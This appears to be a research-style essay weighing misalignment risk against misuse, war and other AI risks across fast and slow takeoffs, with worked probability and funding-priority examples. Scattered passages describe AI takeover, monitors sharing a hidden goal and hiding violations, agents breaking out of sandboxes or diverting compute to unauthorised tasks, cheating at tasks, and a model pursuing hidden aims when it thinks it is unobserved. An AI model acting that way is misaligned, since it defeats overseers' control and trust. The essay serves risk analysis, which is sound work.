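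Hanson told AI Impacts that people had been distancing themselves from foom without giving him many other reasons to start early. Adamczewski (2019) set out what they were arguing instead in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. Nick Bostrom had made the older case in his book *Superintelligence*, arguing that the alignment problem combined with a sudden jump in capability made an existential catastrophe likely. Several parts of his argument relied on the jump. It could give one AI a decisive advantage over all the others, and it would prevent people from solving alignment by trial and error. It also meant that a treacherous turn might come without any clumsy earlier attempts as a warning.

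By 2019, Christiano and Katja Grace were arguing that misaligned AI could stop human values from shaping the future even if AI progress was gradual. Others made arguments unrelated to alignment, about misuse, war between great powers and competition that erodes human values.

Adamczewski separated the arguments for giving priority to AI and asked which of them motivate the people who do so. He didn't conclude that the case for worrying about misalignment has weakened, though someone might infer this from the popularity of those other arguments.

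What a field talks about can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 80 of whom worry mainly about misalignment. Then 300 more join, many of them from cybersecurity and international relations, and 60 of the newcomers worry mainly about misalignment. The share of researchers who worry mainly about misalignment has dropped from 80% to 35%, though their number has risen from 80 to 140 and none of the original 80 has found a flaw in the argument for misalignment risk.

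*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Richard Ngo, 2019) contains the published reasoning closest to this inference. Ngo observed that people were giving many different arguments for the same conclusion, and took this as weak evidence against the quality of the arguments. If a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, its members may be rationalising. But this suspicion applies to all the arguments, including the newer ones about misuse and war, so it gives no reason to shift concern from misalignment to those other risks.

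"Weak" is also the right word for how much such a shift can tell us. Say there is a 20% chance that the misalignment argument is unsound. If it is, there is a 90% chance that writers will turn to misuse and war. If it is sound, there is still a 75% chance, because AI is becoming useful to criminals and armies anyway. Seeing writers turn to misuse and war should raise the 20% to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 23%.

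Some people also continued to defend the argument. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a later catalogue, gives separate counterarguments to each argument. For the argument that highly competent AIs with bad goals will end up in control, it cites favourable discussions by Bostrom in 2014, Christiano in 2021, Ajeya Cotra in 2023 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2024. Its counterarguments are that it is unclear whether AIs will tend to have goals that are bad for people, or whether competence beats every other form of power in the end, and that the argument also seems to apply to corporations, which haven't destroyed humanity. Any of these would be a better reason to lower one's estimate of misalignment risk than a count of recent articles about war.

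One inference similar to the faulty one is sound. Many people stopped assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities because they had come to think it unlikely. If they were right, anyone whose estimate of misalignment risk relied on a jump should lower that estimate, by an amount that depends on how dangerous they think gradual progress is. Evidence about jumps justifies this revision, regardless of what has been written about misuse.

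### What a disaster would probably look like

Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagined in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that the arrival of AGI had gone very badly, and asked what the cause would have been. He considered catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, a seizure of power by a few people, and a shift in world power towards authoritarian states. He guessed that the most likely answer was a "hot mess" of many factors rather than any one of these alone, and compared it to the outbreak of the First World War.

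Barak's forecast is conditional on things going badly, so it doesn't show that a takeover by misaligned AI is unlikely. Suppose such takeovers make up a quarter of the bad futures (an invented figure, since Barak gives none). The risk of a takeover is then 1% if bad futures have a 4% chance, and 10% if they have a 40% chance. Barak thinks it more likely than not that things will go well, which is compatible with either a 4% or a 40% chance of a bad future.

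His categories also overlap, as he points out, and one of his examples shows how much this matters. In his story, people blame AI for job losses, data centre construction slows, and a terrorist group uses AI in an attack. The American government then restricts new models to national security and research inside the laboratories. Rumours spread about how powerful these hidden models are, partly because one or two have acted in the outside world without permission. China starts a secret programme too. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

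Under the counting rule used here, this outcome counts as misalignment if the war would not have happened had those models behaved as intended, though most people would just call it a war. It is unclear from the story whether the war would have happened anyway, since fear of the other side's research might have been enough to start it. A "hot mess" can therefore include a good deal of misalignment risk, and treating the whole category as an alternative to misalignment makes misalignment look rarer than it is.

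*Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) similarly describes many harms arriving at once, and warns against treating them as competing scenarios. If the scenarios don't compete, finding one more likely is no reason to think another less likely.

Barak's separate argument that misalignment itself is manageable is the one that bears on absolute risk. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may misread a task, cheat at it or break common-sense limits to finish it, but don't pretend to do it while pursuing an unrelated goal of their own. The misbehaviour that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1 fits this description because it served the user's task. Barak allows that more capable models might begin to scheme, and wants developers to monitor models throughout training to catch scheming early.

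If misalignment stays bounded, AIs can monitor other AIs. Suppose each monitor misses 20% of violations. If three monitors make independent mistakes, they all miss the same violation only 0.8% of the time. But if the monitors share a hidden goal with the model they watch, all three may deliberately not report a violation, and adding more monitors doesn't help. The argument therefore depends heavily on the absence of scheming, which is also the hardest thing to test.

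Barak also considers what happens as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. He treats misalignment as a quantity that changes continuously, and finds it hard to believe that the rate of change would be exactly zero, so misalignment should either grow or shrink. After twenty generations, about 12% of the original misalignment is left if each generation is 10% less misaligned than the last, but there is nearly seven times as much if each is 10% more misaligned. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but says this remains to be seen.

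A third possibility is that misalignment could rise for a while and then level off as repairs catch up with new faults, as it does in EleutherAI's model. Its rate of change would then naturally approach zero, with no fine balance needed, and the level at which misalignment settled would matter most.

Barak's forecast alone gives at most an upper limit on the risk of misalignment. Someone who thinks bad futures have only a 4% chance must also think a misaligned takeover has at most a 4% chance. For anyone who thinks bad futures are more likely than that, the case for a low misalignment risk has to come from the argument about bounded misalignment.

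### Control without safety

Even if developers can correct misaligned AI, total risk is low only if the risk from other sources is also low. In *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Nielsen (2025) argued that many people find it implausible that AI would go "rogue" and then mistakenly dismiss all existential risk from AI. He thought the basic danger was the power that superintelligence confers, whether people or machines wield it.

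Nielsen is most worried about "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap and easy to make and could kill most or all of humanity. One candidate is a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Another is mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones, so immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria. Scientists were working on some basic elements of mirror life until many publicly gave it up as too dangerous. A superintelligence that did exactly what its users asked could help them find such recipes much sooner.

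Nobody knows whether any recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen admits that his case rests partly on toy models, and that an acquaintance he greatly respects considers the idea extremely unlikely. He offers fire as a mild example of cheap destruction. One person can start a fire for nothing and cause enormous damage, and in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion. The example also slightly weakens his case, because it shows a society living with an easy means of destruction by paying heavily for defences.

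His objection to the inference doesn't depend on his being right about recipes for ruin. Anyone who infers "AI is safe" from "AI won't go rogue" needs a reason to think that no such technology exists, that defences would hold, or that nobody would use it. They also need reasons to rule out war and seizures of power.

Clear examples of people making the mistake are harder to find. Nielsen's example is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who was irritated by the "paperclip" story, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips destroys everything else to make more. But Nielsen describes Pinker as otherwise quite sympathetic to concerns about existential risk, and his irritation with one story doesn't show how high he thinks the total risk is. The inference is also harmless when people use "AI risk" to mean only misalignment, but it becomes a problem when someone else takes their conclusion to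 cover every way that AI could do harm.

*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, handles the same premise more carefully. Its writer had talked to a researcher who was fairly sure alignment would be solved by default. The writer thought such optimism should make people care more about problems that remain once AI is safe in the narrow sense, such as keeping it secure and using it responsibly.

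Nielsen's argument only partly supports the idea that other risks grow in a slow takeoff. He expects societies to handle many problems as they arise, as they did with damage to the ozone layer. He doubts they can keep doing so, because institutions can keep up only if superintelligence improves slowly enough. A slow takeoff might meet that condition, and would then also lower the risk that worries him most.

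### Safer alignment and safer takeoff

*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* also gives a reason to think slow takeoff is safer. If takeoff is slow enough, people can invest in defensive technology and use trusted AIs to oversee newer ones, which makes it harder for powerful AIs to disempower humanity. In a comment below the post, however, the writer sees a pretty high risk of war throughout the transition to advanced AI, until the great powers have an AI-backed treaty, one side has won, or defence has somehow become dominant. So someone can believe that slow takeoff is safer for alignment without believing that it is safer overall.

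To tell whether a slower takeoff is safer overall, we have to compare the fall in misalignment risk with the rise in risk from other sources. Suppose a one-year takeoff has a 20% risk from misalignment and a 5% risk from other sources, and that the two don't overlap. If a slower takeoff cuts misalignment risk to 14%, it is safer overall only if the risk from other sources stays below 11%. If it cuts misalignment risk to 5%, that limit rises to 20%. The table converts these limits into the highest yearly hazard from other sources at which the slower takeoff is still safer overall.

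| Length of takeoff | If misalignment risk falls to 14% | If misalignment risk falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.8% a year | 11.2% a year |
| 5 years | 2.3% a year | 4.5% a year |
| 10 years | 1.2% a year | 2.2% a year |
| 20 years | 0.6% a year | 1.1% a year |

In the one-year takeoff, the other sources have a hazard of 5.1% a year. A two-year takeoff is therefore safer overall even if that hazard doesn't change. A ten-year takeoff with the smaller gain in alignment is safer only if that hazard is less than a quarter as high each year. That could be true, since much of the ten years would pass with weaker AI, but the claim needs support.

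Showing this requires a separate estimate for each of the other sources of risk, because extra time affects them differently. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Cheap code lets developers fix old faults without giving up new features, and AI agents could give a small hospital the round-the-clock security staff it can't afford today. He is less sure about biological weapons. The evidence there would have to include how fast governments can build systems to detect new viruses and make vaccines, and whether companies screen DNA orders. For war, it would have to cover how often crises arise while the balance of power is changing, and how many escalate.

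Extra years also help only if people use them. Barak notes that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but sluggishly to climate change, and he wouldn't assume that a pause in AI development automatically gives people useful time to adapt. A slow takeoff may look more like climate change, with diffuse, gradual and politically contested harms. If so, its gradual pace would itself slow the response.

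How people slow AI down also matters. If governments stop companies from training new models but let them keep selling existing ones, the companies may compete harder for customers during the pause. Barak thinks measures against one bad scenario can worsen another, so evidence about one kind of slowdown may not apply to another.

People who think misalignment makes up most of the total risk need little further argument to conclude that a takeoff with less misalignment risk is safer overall. If someone puts misalignment risk at 95% in a fast takeoff and 70% in a slow one, and the risk from other sources at 1% in the fast one, the slow takeoff is safer overall unless the risk from other sources rises above 26%. But for someone who puts misalignment risk at 2% in a fast takeoff, better alignment can lower the total by at most two percentage points, and even a small rise in the risk of war could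 outweigh that.

### When correction seems to achieve nothing

The opposite mistake is to conclude that correcting misaligned AI is useless because total risk is still high. Nielsen comes close to this mistake. He thinks that alignment work often speeds up dangerous AI. His example is training on human ratings, which he says made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product and so helped start a race towards superintelligence. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or a similarly bad outcome more likely.

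That claim is about total risk, so it is consistent with Nielsen's view that the same people are reducing certain kinds of risk. In the earlier example where correction made AI reliable enough to misuse, total risk rose from 25% to 32% as models spread, but it would have been 35% without the correction. Correction fails to lower total risk only if it adds at least as much risk as it removes. Nielsen thinks this is true of much alignment work, but he gives no figures.

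People can similarly misread a constant misalignment risk. Suppose the risk is 20% in a fast takeoff but would be 32% in a slow one without correction, because more developers would be running dangerous systems for more years. If correction removes three eighths of the slow takeoff's risk, it falls back to 20%. Someone comparing the two takeoffs would see no difference and might conclude that correction had failed, even though it had prevented 12 percentage points of risk. The feedback claim would still be false in this example, because the slow takeoff did not lower misalignment risk below 20%.

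Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, construct an argument that safety measures could make things worse. If AI is bound to fail eventually, and more powerful AI does more damage when it fails, then measures that postpone the failure lead to a bigger disaster, just as a climber who is certain to fall is hurt more by falling later. The argument depends on failure being certain. Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of damage and a later one 15. If safety work postpones the failure but also cuts its chance from 100% to 60%, the expected damage is 9 units, slightly less than the original 10. If the chance stays at 100%, the damage is 15.

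### Compared with what, out of what total, and given what

Suppose an adviser tells a minister that misalignment is only a quarter of the problem in a slow takeoff. The minister could easily hear this as good news about alignment, and three questions would show whether it is.

The first question is what the total risk is, because a quarter of it could again be a risk of 1% or of 10%. Sohl-Dickstein recommends judging each AI risk by its own probability and severity. If the adviser had done that, they would have given the absolute figure from the start.

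Next the minister should ask how the misalignment risk compares with the risk in a fast takeoff. If the quarter means a 10% risk, and misalignment risk would also be 10% in a fast takeoff, then slow takeoff doesn't lower it. The minister might also want a comparison with a slow takeoff in which nobody corrects anything, since that would show how much correction reduces the risk.

The remaining question is what conditions the quarter depends on. It may be a share of only the futures that end in catastrophe, like Barak's forecast, or it may apply only if takeoff is slowed by a treaty that might never exist. It may also apply only if people keep doing the work whose value is in question. In the expert survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, for example, the estimate for misalignment nearly halved when the experts assumed pragmatic safety measures. An adviser who used the lower figure to argue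 that those measures were unnecessary would be relying on a forecast that holds only if they are taken.

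## What each claim implies for priorities

Suppose a funder has 100 units of money for reducing AI risk and divides them by each source's share of the risk. In a fast takeoff with a 20% risk from misalignment and a 5% risk from other sources, misalignment gets 80 units. In a slow takeoff where the misalignment risk stays at 20% and the other risk rises to 20%, misalignment gets 50. Its budget is three eighths smaller, although a misalignment catastrophe is just as likely.

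Meanwhile, the total risk has grown from 25% to 40%, which seems like a reason to spend more overall. If the budget grew in proportion, from 100 to 160 units, misalignment's half would still be 80 units. Dividing the budget by share can also give misalignment too much. If a slow takeoff lowered M to 15% and O to 2%, misalignment would get 88 of the original 100 units, up from 80 when its risk was higher.

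### What one more unit of work achieves

A funder who wants to lower total risk should ask what the next unit of work would do. The *marginal effect* of work on a source is the fall in total risk, in percentage points, that one more unit buys:

marginal effect = risk from the source × fraction of that risk the unit removes.

Suppose the risk from misalignment (M) is 10% and the risk from other sources (O) is 20%. If a unit of work on misalignment removes 3% of M, it lowers the total risk by 0.3 percentage points. If a unit of work on the other sources removes 1% of O, it lowers the total risk by 0.2 points. The next unit is then better spent on misalignment, even though misalignment makes up only a third of the total risk. If the two fractions are swapped, which the definition equally allows, the next unit is better spent on the other sources, where it lowers the total risk by 0.6 points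 rather than 0.1.

Dividing money according to each source's share of total risk is exactly right when one funder pays for all the work, the budget is fixed, and each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of each source's original risk. The effect of a little more spending on a source is then proportional to its original risk divided by what the funder already spends on it. If both risks are 20%, and the funder spends 80 units on misalignment and 20 on the rest, that ratio is 20/80 = 0.25 for misalignment and 20/20 = 1 for the rest. The funder should move money until both get 50 units. The share claim would then be a good reason to take money from misalignment work, though misalignment risk would go up as a result.

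Real funders are rarely in that situation, because budgets can grow, work reduces some risks much more than others, and other funders control most of the money. Suppose misalignment and all other risks each make up 50% of the total. If other funders already spend 90 units on misalignment and 10 on the other risks, a small foundation's first unit does nine times as much good on the other risks. If those amounts are reversed, it does nine times as much good on misalignment, even though the shares of risk are the same.

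### Severity and side effects

A percentage point of risk from one source may matter more than a point from another. In the first example, work on misalignment reduced risk by 0.3 points and work on other sources reduced it by 0.2. If the other catastrophes do half as much lasting damage as misalignment, the 0.2 counts as only 0.1, which strengthens the case for working on misalignment. If the main other risk is a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and the funder judges that twice as bad as an AI takeover, the 0.2 counts as 0.4 and work on other sources becomes the higher priority.

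Some work lowers several risks at once. Better security on a developer's servers makes it harder for an AI to copy itself out and for a thief to steal the model. If a unit of security work lowers M and O by 0.18 points each, it lowers the total by 0.36 points. That is more than either kind of specialised work achieves, even though security isn't the best way to lower either risk on its own.

Alignment work can also have harmful side effects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. If a unit of alignment work lowers M by 0.3 points but raises O by 0.15, it lowers total risk by only 0.15 points. The funder should then prefer work on other sources, which lowers total risk by 0.2 points per unit.

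### How one danger changes the value of averting another

Adding up the percentage points taken off each risk gives a good estimate of the total reduction only when the risks are small. Getting through a takeoff requires avoiding both a misalignment catastrophe and every other kind. If M is the risk of a misalignment catastrophe with the other sources of risk removed, O is the risk from those other sources, and the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − M) × (1 − O). Lowering M by one percentage point therefore raises that chance by 0.95 points when O is 5%, but by only 0.80 points when O is 20%.

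The growth of other risks is a legitimate reason to value misalignment work a little less, because some of the people it saves would die of something else. The reduction is 16%, well under half the cut the funder made by dividing according to share. The reduction is also smaller when the risks are smaller. In an online discussion, the philosopher Adam Elga gave the example of two dangers, one that people have a 90% chance of surviving and another that they have a 99% chance of surviving. A small increase in the chance of surviving the first is worth 10% more than an equal increase for the second. He agreed that the difference is modest when people have at least a 90% chance of surviving each danger.

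People handle this kind of problem poorly when the risks are large. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked about 2,000 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent dangers. Participants rightly gave more to the dangers that money would reduce more, but they gave too little to the dangers people were least likely to survive, and they spread the money too evenly. Rewording the problem didn't help, even when the researchers calculated the relevant ratio for them. The participants were members of the public, so policymakers might do better.

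As a remedy, the researchers suggest showing decision-makers whole budgets, each labelled with the overall risk that remains. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, M and O both start at 20%. Spending the full budget on M would lower it by 10 percentage points, while spending it all on O would lower O by 6. Half the budget would do half as much.

| Budget | M | O | Chance of avoiding both |
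|---|---|---|---|
| All on misalignment | 10% | 20% | 72.0% |
| Half on each | 15% | 17% | 70.6% |
| All on other sources | 20% | 14% | 68.8% |

Someone going by the equal shares of risk would choose the middle row, which is worse than the top one. The best budget in this example goes entirely to one risk because returns never diminish. If they did, it would usually fund work on both.

A larger total risk also does not necessarily deserve a larger total budget. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) study disasters that leave people alive but poorer. In one of their examples, society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert a disaster that would halve future consumption. If a second such disaster is also coming, society would give up 40% to avert the first, because losses hurt more when people are already poor. But it would give up only 60% to avert both, less than the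 sum of 40% for each. If averting each costs 35%, society does best to avert exactly one, although averting either looks worthwhile if the other is assumed to be coming.

For dangers that end humanity's future, a high background risk can have the opposite effect. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose every century carries the same risk of extinction. At 1% a century, people who survive this century can expect about a hundred centuries, counting this one. At 20%, they can expect five, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds a twentieth as much expected future. The objection is much weaker if the danger is concentrated in the takeoff and falls afterwards, but not if a slow takeoff only leads into centuries of misuse and war.

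### Push for slow, prepare for fast

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would bring far more safety work. They therefore concluded that people should generally push towards a slow takeoff, because it is more likely to go well, but that people doing safety research now should mostly prepare for a fast one, because fewer others will be there to help.

The second conclusion depends on diminishing returns. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a simple model of them. Suppose nobody knows how much work alignment needs, except that it lies between 10 and 1,000,000 units, with every tenfold range equally likely. There are five such ranges. If people do 100 units of work before the critical try, they have covered one range and have a 20% chance of success. If they do 10,000, they have a 60% chance. One more unit after z units adds

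1 / (z × ln(1,000,000 / 10)) ≈ 1 / (11.5 × z)

to the chance. That is about 0.087 percentage points when z is 100 and 0.00087 when z is 10,000. The same unit does a hundred times as much good where people have done a hundredth of the work.

Now suppose there are 100 units in a fast takeoff and 10,000 in a slow one. Work that helps only in a fast takeoff is then the better choice unless the chance of a fast takeoff is below about 1%. If a slow takeoff brings many people who correct misaligned AI, one more person adds little, so the feedback claim can validly support a lower priority for misalignment. This argument depends on those people actually doing this work, but not on misalignment's share of total risk, so it would hold equally well if misuse and war didn't exist.

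The same figures support the advice to push for slow takeoff. Moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow takeoff raises the overall chance of success by 0.4 points, which is 1% of the 40-point gap between the chances of success in a slow takeoff (60%) and a fast one (20%). If a fast takeoff has a 20% chance, it would take about 26 extra units of work aimed at the fast case to achieve the same gain. Those units would raise the chance of success in a fast takeoff by two points, and the overall chance by a fifth of that, or 0.4 points.

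But the advice to push for slow takeoff depends on the feedback claim and on the other risks not growing too much. If the strict share claim is true, with M at 20% either way and O rising from 5% to 20% in a slow takeoff, each percentage point of probability moved from fast to slow takeoff adds 0.15 percentage points to total risk. Anyone who believes that should want a fast takeoff, other things equal, though people who cite misalignment's smaller share as reassurance rarely draw this conclusion.

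The model of diminishing returns can also fail. If the first 1,000 units of work have to go into a prerequisite, such as tools for reading an AI's inner workings, then adding one unit to 100 achieves nothing. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post similarly worried that extra work might do the most good at some middle level of difficulty. The reply was that this should change the answer only modestly, since nobody has robust evidence about how hard the problem is.

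### Problems that industry won't solve by default

Shlegeris argued in 2022 that slow takeoff changes which alignment work is worth doing. If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will appear first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies will work hard on them. He concluded that people mainly concerned about catastrophe should anticipate which parts of the problem companies won't deal with by default, and work on those.

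This is a strong reply to anyone who would leave alignment to the many others working on it, because they won't spread their effort evenly. Suppose 9,990 of the 10,000 units in a slow takeoff go to faults that annoy customers, and 10 go to faults that appear only when an AI could take over. If the second kind of fault is as uncertain as the first, a unit spent on it is worth ten times as much as a unit added to the 100 in a fast takeoff, even though the slow takeoff has 100 times as many units overall.

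The size of the gap depends on what weak systems do wrong. One commenter imagined a language model that prefers writing romance to anything else and steers its answers that way whenever it thinks it isn't in training. Its developer would lose money when users got romance they didn't want, and would have to study hidden aims to stop it. If weak models only follow instructions clumsily, companies may fix that without learning much about takeover, and the priorities would be much like those for a fast takeoff. The agents of 2026 fall somewhere between these cases, because they break out of sandboxes, which companies want to prevent, but do it to finish the user's task.

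Another possible priority is making safety measures less expensive and faster to apply, since a slow takeoff may involve many developers who all have to adopt them. A company might accept a measure that adds 1% to its costs, but is much less likely to accept one that needs a hundred times the computing power and three years of tests.

### Work that takes years

Hanson's case for waiting assumes that a large push later can replace a small effort now. That assumption fails for work whose stages must happen in order. Suppose a research programme has six stages of a year each, and a five-year takeoff begins two years from now. If researchers start today, they finish a year before the takeoff ends. If they wait until it begins, they finish a year after it ends, however many researchers there are.

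Getting a result accepted can take longer than discovering it. Scientists needed decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. Bias in machine learning became widely recognised as a problem in roughly five years, but well before there were settled best practices. Alignment may need rules like those engineers have for bridges, which everybody follows and the law enforces. An early result could also save years of misdirected effort. If current methods can't produce safe AI, people would much rather find out before building an industry on them.

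Ord weighed these considerations in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He thought specific research done decades early could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because people would often be working on the wrong thing. He also thought work that changes the direction of a field or helps it grow could be worth ten times as much if done early. He was least certain about work done in stages, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

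He was writing when experts' median forecast for human-level AI was 2040 or 2050. On current forecasts, there is much less time for field-building to produce results and much less risk of studying the wrong kind of AI. Both changes favour direct research over recruitment, unless one is confident that the takeoff itself will last a decade or more.

### When everyone relies on everyone else

The figure of 10,000 units in a slow takeoff is a forecast of how much other people will contribute. Suppose a hundred organisations plan to contribute 100 units each. If one drops out, the chance of success falls from 60% to 59.9%, so each can reasonably conclude that it isn't needed. If ninety-nine drop out for that reason, the chance falls to 20%.

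*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents an economic model of a related problem, in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents that divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. Diversion makes useful AI work scarcer and therefore more valuable, which gives the agents some reason to return to it. But markets correct only part of the problem, because diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm, and each firm treats that chance as fixed when it decides how much AI to install.

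In the model, more checking by every firm doesn't always help. Wages rise as the agents do more useful work, which makes that work less profitable and cancels some of the improvement. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can make people better off. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied fairly little diversion for now. Those estimates are a weak basis for reassurance, but the incentive problem doesn't depend on them. A funder who expects others to correct misaligned AI should check what those others have committed to, and be ready to step in if they don't do it.

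### Averaging over takeoff scenarios

Nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, so the value of a unit of work is an average over the possibilities:

value = sum of (probability of each scenario × marginal effect in that scenario).

In the example below, a fast takeoff has a 20% chance and a slow one has an 80% chance. The effects are invented and are given in percentage points of total risk per unit.

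| Work | Effect if fast | Effect if slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans for a sudden takeoff | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.116 |
| Methods for detecting hidden aims | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.132 |
| Defences against engineered pathogens | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.084 |

Someone who plans only for the likelier scenario would choose the pathogen defences, even though they rank last on average across the two scenarios. Detecting hidden aims ranks first on average, although it isn't the best choice in either scenario.

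Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied this method to timelines, comparing work for AI that arrives within twenty years with work for AI that arrives in the five decades after. He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late case would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying gives

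0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so a unit of work for early AI was worth about three times as much, even though early AI seemed much less likely. The estimates varied widely. Replacing the ten with the lowest answer, 1.4, gives 0.46, and the highest, 30, gives 9.9.

Cotton-Barratt then made the opposite assumption about other people's efforts, that work attracts more work, so 1% more today means 1% more at every later date. The comparison then depends on how much people have already done on each problem. The median ratio for that was three, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work for late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early AI. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two results. The same doubt applies to slow takeoff, because a paper that brings ten new researchers into the field does much more than add one unit to 10,000.

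A post on the weblog Multiplier works through a more recent case, whether to take a master's degree in public policy. It starts with Greenblatt's rough view of when the important decisions about AI will happen: 15% before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. It then weights work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. After rescaling, the years before 2029 account for 44% of the total and the years after 2036 for 13%. With these weights, the degree no longer looked worthwhile. The weights came from answers to a slightly different survey question, so the method is more useful than the result.

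Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world then copes with its other problems. The researchers estimated that the future after a prevented takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than 2027, partly because they expect a slower takeoff with the later date. They admitted that they could have reached the opposite ranking if they had done the exercise on another day.

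Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers who can start at once should probably focus on the short timeline, which leaves little time to train anyone else. Funders may do more good in the 2035 case, because a slower takeoff could give them years to pay for trustworthy AI researchers. That isn't a reason to hoard money, since the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found that spending plans that do well across many scenarios also involve spending at a higher rate.

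### Decisions that change the speed

Averaging over takeoff speeds with fixed probabilities works only for choices that don't affect the speed; otherwise, the probabilities have to change with the choice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing a strategy, even if that assumption is reasonable for technical research.

Take a total risk of 25% in a fast takeoff and 16% in a slow one, with a 20% chance of the fast one. The average risk is 17.8%. A new technique would cut the risk in a fast takeoff to 23% and do nothing in a slow one. But it also makes AI easier to improve, and so raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 30%. The average becomes

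0.3 × 23% + 0.7 × 16% = 18.1%.

A researcher who assumed a fast takeoff would count the technique as a two-point gain, even though it has made the world slightly more dangerous. The technique would be worth having only if it left the chance of a fast takeoff below about 26%.

Their example was AI that closely imitates the brain. It would be hard to understand, which is bad if takeoff is fast. But it might also have difficulty improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They suggested that people might therefore prefer this design, despite the usual safety objection to it. They also worried that warnings about self-improving AI could encourage someone to build it.

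Governments face this problem more directly than researchers do. A limit on computing power can change the length of the takeoff, the number of developers and the risk of war at the same time. An official who evaluates the limit by assuming that takeoff will be slow anyway ignores the main benefit it might have, which is to slow takeoff down.

### The estimates a funder or government would need

To compare two projects, a decision-maker needs at least rough answers to these questions:

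- How likely is each takeoff scenario, and would either project change that?
- What is the absolute risk from each source in each scenario, under one rule for catastrophes with several causes?
- How much work will other people do on each source, and on which parts of it?
- How much would one more unit of work lower each risk, including any risk it raises?
- How long does the work take to become useful, and does it have to finish before the critical try?
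- How bad would each kind of catastrophe be, and could people recover?

Researchers have published many estimates of absolute risk but very few of the effect of extra work. The expert survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues comes fairly close to estimating that effect, because it estimates each risk with and without pragmatic safety measures. But the difference between the two estimates is the effect of a whole package, and one measure may account for nearly all of the difference. The survey also doesn't estimate the resources the package would require.

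More detailed models could help find that measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides a cyberattack into steps and estimates how much AI helps with each, so that defenders can spend money where an attacker is most likely to get stuck. This is harder for misalignment because nobody has watched an AI attempt each step of a takeover. A funder could still start with how much work other people will do, because budgets and hiring plans are much easier to find out than the probability of a catastrophe. This was also the quantity that varied most among Cotton-Barratt's colleagues.
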